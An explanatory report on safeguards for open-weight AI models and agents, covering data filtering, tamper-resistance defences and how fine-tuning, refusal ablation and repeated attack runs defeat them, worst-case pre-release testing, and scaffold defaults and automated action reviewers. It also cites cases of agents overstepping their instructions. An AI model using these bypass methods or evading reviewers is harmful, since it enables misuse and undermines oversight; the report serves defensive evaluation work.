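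A current model can also take in a lot of text at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the company's newest open-weight model in October 2026, gives the model's context limit as a million tokens, or roughly seven novels. An agent can fill that space with text from the web, files on its owner's disk or another model's answers to its questions.

### Answering with the paper in hand

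O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information they had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the collection of biology papers used to build their blocklist. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would struggle with without the abstract but find trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the question and the abstract.

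Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version. Filtering had left general reading ability intact, which was almost all these questions required.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them clearly less likely to give the right answer, even when the text they were given contained it. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of a subject, so it interferes with reading about the subject as well as recalling it.

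None of the defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts. The attack probably worked because it countered each safeguard. Fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, and the abstracts then supply the information that filtering removed.

The second safeguard, circuit breaking, could still stop someone who can give the agent documents but can't change its weights, such as a customer of the company that runs it. That protection depends on the company leaving the weights unchanged, since even harmless fine-tuning can undo it.

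The open-book test was easier than an agent's work in one respect, because every question came with the right abstract. An agent has to find the document, judge whether it is reliable and often combine it with others. But the models tested were much weaker than current agents, which would probably make better use of what they found.

O'Brien and colleagues add that when a search tool can find the harmful information, the model may not help the abuser much, since a person could use the same tool directly. This is convincing for questions like theirs, which a non-expert could answer after reading one abstract, but less so when the answer is spread over fifty technical papers that the abuser couldn't follow, or when the agent also acts on what it reads.

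The same weakness can be useful for a hosted model, because the host could leave dual-use knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that only trusted users' agents can open. On a downloaded copy, though, the user decides what goes into the context.

### Looking up facts and practising a skill

An agent can look up a fact, such as which version of a program contains a flaw. Skill is harder to look up because it means making many small decisions well, such as how to interpret an error message, what to try next and when to give up on an approach. A document can describe those decisions, but reading it isn't enough to learn the skill, just as reading a surgery textbook isn't enough to learn to operate. Agents learn much of this skill by practice, through reinforcement learning.

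Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares two open-weight models and shows how much of hacking is skill in this sense. Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. It kept track of the state of an attack, interpreted the output of its tools correctly, recovered from failed approaches and more often turned partial findings into confirmed results. GLM-5.2 couldn't have made up these differences by searching for more facts about computer security.

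The distinction isn't sharp, because a detailed worked example can turn a task that needs skill into one that mostly needs copying, and a ready-made program can do work the agent couldn't do itself. An agent can also hand the difficult part to another model. If that model is hosted, the request has to get past the host's classifiers. An unfiltered open-weight model has no such obstacle, but an abuser who already has one may not need the filtered model.

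A developer who wants to leave out a skill therefore has to withhold practice at it as well as text about it. This is difficult for cyberattack skills because much of the practice is ordinary programming. For example, finding out why a program crashes is an early step in turning a flaw into an attack, but it is also everyday work for software engineers, so few customers would want a coding agent that had never learned to do it.

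### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking practice

Moonshot tried this on a much larger scale than any of the research on filtering. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has about 2.8 trillion parameters. That is roughly 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in early November.

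The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of task. As Moonshot increased this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training (a late stage with a larger share of specialised material) and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which the model practises). Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

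It then compared the released model with an unfiltered version, trained without the removal. The internal test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released model.

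Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33 on the same test. The score rose by 48 points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it. The model made about five sixths of the larger gain even though Moonshot had removed the security material it recognised from the training data. Moonshot says that better general coding data made the model better at security too. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving.

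The comparison is weaker evidence about filtering a subject from the start of training, because Moonshot began with Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Removing security material from the later stages could affect only what those stages added. A developer who also kept it out of pretraining might lower the score further, but the model would still learn from all the general programming material.

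The 81% figure also doesn't mean that the model can break into four out of five real systems. Kimi K3 scored 33 on Moonshot's test, yet TechInformed reported that it reached code execution on none of the 41 Chrome vulnerabilities in the British and American government assessment. Moonshot's tasks are evidently much easier than those. Still, according to Colville, the released model got the highest score of any open-weight model on the cybersecurity benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and it declined no questions there on safety grounds.

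A model's refusals don't make up for knowledge that the filtering left in. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its refusals were easy to bypass in every area they tested.

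Moonshot's stated aim, which The Indian Express quotes, was to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of what any AI model can do in hacking. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A modest reduction in hacking ability could be enough to meet that standard while leaving an abuser with a very capable agent.

Other Chinese developers have made similar cuts. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Moonshot's figures are more informative than most such announcements because they compare the same model with and without the removal.

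### What happens over a whole attack

A drop from 90.5% to 81.0% doubles the share of tasks that the agent fails, from 9.5% to 19%. Whether that protects anyone depends on how many steps in a row the agent must get right and how often it can retry.

Here is an illustration with invented conditions. An attack has five stages, and the agent has to complete all of them. The stages are independent, so the result of one try has no effect on the chance of success at the next. Moonshot's two scores stand in for the chance of completing a stage on one try, although they really measure whole exploits and already allow three attempts. If p is the chance of success per try, k the number of tries at each stage and n the number of stages, the chance of completing the attack is

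$$P=\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)^n$$

With one try per stage, the unfiltered agent succeeds with probability 0.905⁵, or 61%, and the filtered agent with probability 0.81⁵, or 35%. With two tries per stage, the filtered agent fails a stage only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036. It then gets through each stage about 96.4% of the time and all five about 83% of the time, up from 35%.

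| Tries at each stage | Unfiltered agent | Filtered agent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 35% |
| Two | 96% | 83% |
| Three | more than 99% | 97% |

If the agent gets only one chance at each stage, filtering prevents a large share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but if it gets three, filtering prevents very few.

The agent gets the full benefit of a second try only if it can tell which stage went wrong. If the filtered agent checks each stage and repeats only the one that failed, it has an 83% chance of success. If it discovers a failure only at the end and has to start over, two complete runs give it a 58% chance of at least one success. A scaffold that helps an agent test its work as it goes, which ordinary coding agents also need, can therefore make up for much of the skill that a developer has removed.

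Moonshot's results may understate the effect because they allow three attempts at each task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these aren't estimates of what the models would score, but they show how allowing several attempts can make two agents look more alike than they are.

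#### When trying again doesn't help

The illustration assumes that failures are random. Some are, because a language model's output varies between runs and the agent may take a better route the second time. But an agent that fails because it lacks a technique will probably fail again. In the extreme case, the filtered agent always succeeds at the 81% of stages it can do and never at the other 19%. Its chance of getting through five randomly chosen stages is then 35%, however many times it tries. If it lacks a fact, a search might help more than another attempt.

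The stages of a real attack also differ in difficulty. An agent that finds four stages easy but can't do the fifth never completes the attack. Removing one scarce skill could therefore help more than making the agent slightly worse at everything, provided the skill is essential and the agent can't get it elsewhere. We can't tell from Moonshot's single percentage whether its filtering removed such a skill or made the agent slightly worse at everything.

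The number of tries an agent gets also depends on where it is working. An abuser who develops an exploit against a private copy of a program can let the agent fail hundreds of times, paying only for computing, and the agent can see within seconds whether each attempt worked. On somebody else's network, a failed attempt may crash a service, lock an account or alert defenders, so the agent may not get another try.

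Biology offers much less of this quick feedback. A laboratory experiment can take days or weeks, uses up materials, and may fail without showing why. A model with little knowledge of the subject is also less able to notice mistakes in the instructions it finds. Leaving knowledge out is therefore likely to hold back an agent more in biology than in hacking, as long as the missing facts aren't easy to find by searching.

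## How should an agent-capable model be tested before its weights are released?

Moonshot could measure what its filtering removed because it had both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer also needs to compare the model it plans to release with the most dangerous version that a capable outsider could make from it. The developer has to do this before publishing the weights because it can't take them back if the result is bad.

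Developers have tended to report how often the unmodified model refuses unsafe requests, but abusers have little reason to use that version. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test in which journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The creator of the software they used said people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

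Refusals can also hide what a model can do. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and gave the model extra practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

Searching for prompts that get past a model's refusals helps, but it shows only that the model is at least as dangerous as the worst answer the testers found. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) recommend tampering with the model as well, which they compare to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

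The developer also has to decide how capable an attacker to assume. An attacker with unlimited money could train an equally good model from scratch and wouldn't need the release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed someone who couldn't do that but had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. A typical fraudster probably has far fewer resources, but Tse and colleagues point out that a well-resourced team can publish its altered model for everyone else to run.

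### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the most detailed public example of such a test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models before its release. They used further reinforcement learning to bring its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

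For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, some of which a novice would have struggled to assemble. They compared the resulting model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
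| Practical know-how that experts seldom write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

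SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data for that task.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been reduced in this way. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, so the result is only weak evidence against thorough filtering.

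#### Hacking exercises

For cybersecurity, the researchers gave gpt-oss a terminal and a browser and trained it as an agent on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained solutions and tested the agent on professional-level challenges it had not seen in training.

The training raised the model's score slightly, by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. The researchers also used five simulated networks where an agent must chain several actions together. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

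Tampering added so little here partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises. The browser didn't help much either. Even after training, the agent didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, making errors with tools and abandoning promising approaches.

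Wallace and colleagues also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. They fitted the share of challenges solved within k attempts to the formula

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be far more practical on a private copy of some software than on a live system.

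#### What the results meant for the release

OpenAI's internal rules call a biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, although the company also considered threat models and available safeguards.

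OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm with other open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned in this way. With the same fine-tuning, those models could be more capable than their scores suggest, so gpt-oss might add even less risk than the comparison indicated.

Other limits could have made gpt-oss itself look safer than it is. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. The hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Some margins of error were several points wide, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. A determined team could have more time, better data, and attack methods that didn't exist in 2025.

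The hacking results are also too old to show what a new release could do. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts without anyone first tampering with it. A developer that repeated OpenAI's procedure on a current model would start with a much better agent, and couldn't assume that poor time management would keep it harmless.

#### Have other developers done this?

Few developers of open-weight models have reported testing them with their safeguards removed before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for testing models with and without safeguards, found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing the effects of removing them. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

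Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has since reported a worst-case test of Inkling, which it released in July 2026 for uses that include agents. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities, and its internal tests covered misuse of the model with tools. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release.

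### How claims of tamper resistance have failed

Developers take a risk if they skip some of this work because a defence's inventors have already tested it, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) show. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* re-examines two defences, TAR and RepNoise, using the models that their inventors published. RepNoise trains a model so that its intermediate values for harmful requests look like random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's inventors, Tamirisa and colleagues, claimed that it could resist thousands of training steps.

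Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks with the inventors' software, but ran each one five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. In the original tests of TAR, the model did no better than guessing on biosecurity questions after two of the three attacks, and the third raised its accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, the highest accuracy for every attack was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. RepNoise failed in a similar way. In several settings, the most harmful of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

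A single run can mislead. If an attack has a one in five chance of working, a tester who tries it once will usually report that the defence held. An abuser who tries it five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once, and can discard the failures.

Replacing the inventors' training software with a widely used alternative also made the attacks more reliable, as did a minor change to the training schedule. Even without tampering, the first published version of TAR revealed some of the knowledge it was supposed to lack. It scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions under the standard method, which checks only which answer letter the model ranks highest, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers. A later version fixed this weakness but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

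Averages can also hide a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's mean result over a set of attacks, 28 in the version that Qi and colleagues reviewed. Only two used a common, cheaper form of fine-tuning that largely defeated the defence. In an invented example, 26 attacks leave a model with 30% accuracy and two raise it to 65%. The 32.5% average looks like a success, but an abuser would choose one of the two attacks that work.

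Qi and colleagues suggest stating claims about defences the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A developer could similarly say which kinds of tampering a model withstood, with what data and computing power, and for how long.

#### Tampering as a measuring tool

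Che and colleagues tested many more defences, attacking 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in 11 ways each. They had trained nearly all of these versions themselves, using eight methods for unlearning dual-use biology. Five attacks used only prompts and six involved tampering with the model. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples restored over 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had left the model otherwise useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points.

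TAR again resisted better than the others. Its worst result was 36%, compared with 57% or more for the rest. But the TAR model had trouble writing fluently and scored 0.12 out of 1 on a conversation test, while the original Llama scored 0.78. Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss of ability in a TAR model trained to refuse.

The experiment also showed that tampering can help assess hosted models. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Against a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, this held for 60 models. A tampering test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve, though it is no guarantee. All the models came from one small Llama model, and none worked as an agent.

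The attacks tended to succeed or fail together. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in their success, so testers may be able to learn a lot from a few well-chosen attacks. Harmful fine-tuning differed somewhat from the rest, and a test without it would miss the most effective attacks. Testing only fine-tuning would also be incomplete. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that users who run their own models can often manipulate prompts or intermediate values with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues found that refusal ablation defeated a defence built to resist fine-tuning.

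#### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps?

Casper and colleagues reviewed this record and found a large gap between inventors' claims and other teams' results. Papers on defences added after pretraining often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack, the best defences last only several hundred steps. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the figure even lower, at a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

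Part of the gap arises because some figures count examples and others count training steps, and each step usually processes many examples. At 64 examples a step, 10,000 examples take only about 156 steps. But units can't explain the gap for TAR, where both figures are in steps. Its inventors claimed it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000.

### What does it cost to overcome resistance?

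Neither steps nor examples tell a developer what an attack would cost. A common rule of thumb converts them into computing work. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested had 6.9 billion parameters and withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. This gives

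$$C\approx 6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3\times10^{8})\approx1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations. A high-end chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours. The real attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 chip-hours, so they ran at about a quarter of that speed. Even so, Maiwald's group put the cost at only about $50. This was one of the strongest results for any defence, and the computing power needed to match the attack costs less than many video games.

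Attacks on unlearning take even less compute. If the 128 examples in an attack like those by Che and colleagues averaged 500 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once would take about eight seconds at the same assumed speed.

Larger models cost more to train, but perhaps not enough more to deter misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, training on 300 million tokens would take about 3,500 chip-hours at the ideal speed, or 14,000 at the slower one. At the roughly $1.50 an hour implied by the $50 estimate, that would cost between $5,000 and $21,000. The cost would be lower if the model, like many very large ones, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. But an abuser would also need many chips at once just to hold the model, and the skill to make them work together.

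The rule also leaves out much of the cost of reinforcement learning, where an agent has to generate long attempts at each task to learn from. Someone also has to build the tasks and a reliable way of scoring them. This is one reason it was sensible for OpenAI to assume a budget in the millions of dollars, even though removing refusals costs almost nothing.

Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether obtaining the data is a serious obstacle. That probably depends on what the abuser wants. Removing refusals takes few examples, but teaching a missing ability takes accurate specialist material and someone who can recognise it. Making the WMDP material, for example, cost thousands of times as much as the computing for the attack on the filtered models. For abilities like these, data and expertise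 may account for more of the cost than computing does.

### A test for agents

A developer could combine these methods into a test that suits agents better than chat questions do. The developer would give the model harmful tasks that require tools, each paired with a harmless task of similar difficulty. The model would attempt every task before and after tampering, with the same scaffold, permissions and token budget, inside a sealed environment. For each version, the developer would record how often the agent refused, how often it completed the tasks it attempted, and what the tampering cost.

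The tampered versions should include one with its refusals edited out, one with harmful fine-tuning, and one the developer has trained to be as capable as possible in a dangerous subject, with search tools available. Testers should repeat each attack several times and report the worst result as well as the average. They should use one set of tasks to choose the most effective attack and another to report its results, so that a version that happens to suit a few tasks doesn't distort the findings.

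The invented results below show why refusal and completion need separate scores. "Harm overall" combines the two in one number, much as AgentHarm's harm score does.

| Model | Version | Refused | Completed when attempted | Harm overall | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, protected by refusal | Untouched | 70% | 80% | 24% | 85% |
| | Tampered | 2% | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| Skilled, damaged by tampering | Untouched | 70% | 80% | 24% | 85% |
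| | Tampered | 2% | 30% | 29% | 35% |
| Unskilled | Untouched | 5% | 20% | 19% | 25% |
| | Tampered | 0% | 22% | 22% | 27% |

Before tampering, all three models look similar on overall harm, and the unskilled one looks slightly safer than the others. After tampering, the model that relied on refusal completes about three quarters of the harmful tasks. The model that tampering damages also loses its refusals, but it becomes a poor agent, which is the effect SEAM was designed to produce. The unskilled model hardly changes, and its developer should worry more about what further training could teach it.

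Developers should list the resources used to produce each tampered version beside its test results: chip-hours, money, expert time, and the amount and source of the data. The totals should include failed attempts. A developer could then report the most dangerous version obtainable for $100 of computing with public data, and the most dangerous for $1 million with a specialist team. This would be more useful than calling a model "tamper-resistant", because readers could compare the resources required with those available to a particular kind of abuser.

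Most of the parts of such a test already exist. AgentHarm provides paired harmful and harmless tasks for agents, and Hossain and colleagues have built a standard set of tampering attacks, though they score the results with chat requests and a general knowledge test. In 2024, Lermen and colleagues came close to combining the two by running an agent on harmful and harmless tasks before and after refusal ablation, but their study was small and covered only one model and one form of tampering. OpenAI's study covered much stronger tampering and real tool use, but its hacking exercises weren't paired with harmless tasks.

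There is no agreed way to record the resources an attack uses. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing power and effort among the measures in use, and say that nobody yet knows which attacks a test must include and which are redundant. The available test tasks also need improvement. AgentHarm uses imitation tools, which make it safe to run but easier than acting in the real world. The simulated networks that government institutes use are more realistic, but they cover only hacking.

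Even with better tasks, two practical problems would remain. Testers have to create the dangerous version of the model, so they must protect its weights and avoid publishing instructions for making it. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned models private and described its methods only in outline. Outside testers also need access to the weights before release, so the developer has to trust them with a file they could copy.

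Test results can go out of date before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again whenever the training data, training methods, tool use or agent abilities change materially. After publication, other people can keep improving scaffolds and attacks while the weights stay the same, so a developer should leave a margin between the worst result it found and the worst it would accept.

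## What do default settings in agent software contribute?

A model's weights don't change after release, but the people who maintain a scaffold can ship a safer version at any time. Everyone who installs it gets the new default settings. Whoever controls the computer can change those settings, so they won't stop a determined abuser. Safer defaults do more to protect deployers who never change the settings from outsiders who try to misuse their agents.

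### What a scaffold can switch on for its users

The table lists eight defaults a scaffold can ship with. A sandbox is an area of the computer where the agent's commands run, and the operating system blocks them from accessing anything outside it.

| Default | What it prevents | What switching it off takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed execution | Commands that damage or read files elsewhere on the computer | Changing a setting |
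| No network access until the user grants it | Sending private data out, and fetching hostile text or programs | Granting access, to one site or to all |
| A list of allowed tools | Use of tools that the job doesn't need | Editing the list, where one broad entry can undo the rest |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Deletions, payments and messages the user didn't intend | Changing a setting, or approving everything |
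| A spending limit | Runaway loops and unwanted purchases | Raising the number |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but they let someone reconstruct what happened | Turning them off or deleting the files |
| A bundled safety classifier | Harmful requests, hijacking attempts or dangerous commands, depending on the classifier | Not running it |
| A safety system prompt | Some harmful or careless actions, if the model still heeds such text | Deleting the text |

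A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is written, whereas a list of tools only checks names. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people operate through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, and its *Policy as code* warns about this difference. Forbidding the file-writing tool does not make an agent read-only if the agent still has a command line, because commands can write files too.

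Some defaults are less meaningful on a downloaded model. There is no hosting bill, so a spending limit has to cap running time, the number of steps or the agent's access to a payment card. Other defaults, such as blocking network access and messaging, interfere with ordinary work. An agent that answers a company's customers needs both permissions, as does an agent used for the bank fraud.

A safety system prompt is easy to add and can help an unmodified model, but the reminders Gupta and colleagues tried worked much less well on Qwen3-14B than on Llama and Gemma.

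### Three programs with different defaults

OpenClaw and the coding agents OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex are open-source programs that can run open-weight models. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, has published instructions for running OpenClaw with a small local Qwen model in an added sandbox. Docker's example sets the access key, which a hosted model would require, to "not-needed".

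The table compares the programs' defaults as their documentation described them between May and November 2026.

| | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Run without asking inside the project folder | Run without asking | Run without asking on the owner's computer |
| Internet access for commands | Off until the user grants it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing files outside the project | Asks first | Allowed | Allowed through commands |
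| What still triggers a question | Leaving the project folder, using the network, or calling a tool labelled destructive | Reading files that usually hold passwords and keys | Nothing in ordinary use |
| What enforces the limits | The operating system | The program's own rules | The program's own rules, with a sandbox available but off |

Codex has the strictest defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can work freely in the project folder but can't alter the project's version history or Codex's own settings there. Its web search uses a stored index instead of live pages, which reduces the chance that it reads instructions an attacker has just planted. A single launch option removes both the sandbox and the requests for approval, and OpenAI advises against it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of a newer guide to permissions, still recommended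 starting with the mode that asks for approval.

OpenCode's *Permissions* describes default settings that let agents take most actions without asking the user. The program is designed to ask when no rule covers an action, but every agent starts with a rule that allows all actions, so this fallback is never used. The main exception is that the program asks before an agent reads the files in which programmers commonly keep passwords.

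OpenClaw's defaults are looser still. Its agent can run any command on the owner's machine without asking (*Exec approvals*), and the sandbox is off unless the owner enables it (*Sandboxing*). OpenClaw calls the lack of questions "intentional UX" (user experience), reasoning that each installation serves one trusted person who wants an assistant that works without interruption.

That is a reasonable choice for a hobbyist with a spare computer, but it suits a company less well. OpenClaw's own advice is stricter than its defaults. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended that coding agents use a mode in which a second model reviews commands the owner hasn't already allowed. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO* describes the same mode as optional. The sandbox is also strict once somebody turns it on. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, commands in the sandbox have no network access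 and can't alter the system files around them.

Updates can also make default settings looser and riskier after installation. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that an agent with the messaging tool can, by default, pass messages from one chat service to another. Owners who had never set this option got the permissive setting when they upgraded.

Developers of open-weight models can influence these choices by publishing their own scaffold. Mistral, a French company that releases open weights, ships a coding agent called Vibe Code. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes how the agent has separate permissions for each tool and loads settings from a folder only after the user marks it as trusted. However, anyone who downloads the weights can run them in a program with fewer restrictions.

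### Do people keep the defaults?

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though it runs on hosted models and people who run their own models may behave differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

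People who accept most requests may still be reading them. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when there is something substantial to judge.

Anthropic tested how closely people read permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who were told only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful could run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests.

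Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers protecting a real project would probably do better. Still, the decline over a session is good evidence that frequent questions make people less attentive.

Users also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules are very broad. Many allow any code in a general-purpose language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything a shell command could.

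Users become more permissive with experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of this is probably sensible, since people learn which tasks the agent handles well.

Users seem to abandon defaults that keep interrupting them. A sandbox interrupts less, because the agent only has to ask permission to act outside it, but the sandbox needs setting up for each new kind of work. This helps explain why developers have turned to classifiers that review actions in the user's place.

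### Letting a classifier do the reviewing

Anthropic made such a system, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. One part scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, for text meant to hijack it, and adds a warning if it finds any. The other reviews the agent's actions before they run. It skips file reads, because they change nothing, and edits inside the project, because they are easy to undo.

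The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's justification for a bad decision therefore can't sway the reviewer, and hostile text in a web page never reaches it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them so that harmless ones can go ahead. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

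The second pass spares users many needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

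Data from actual use support the same conclusion as the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

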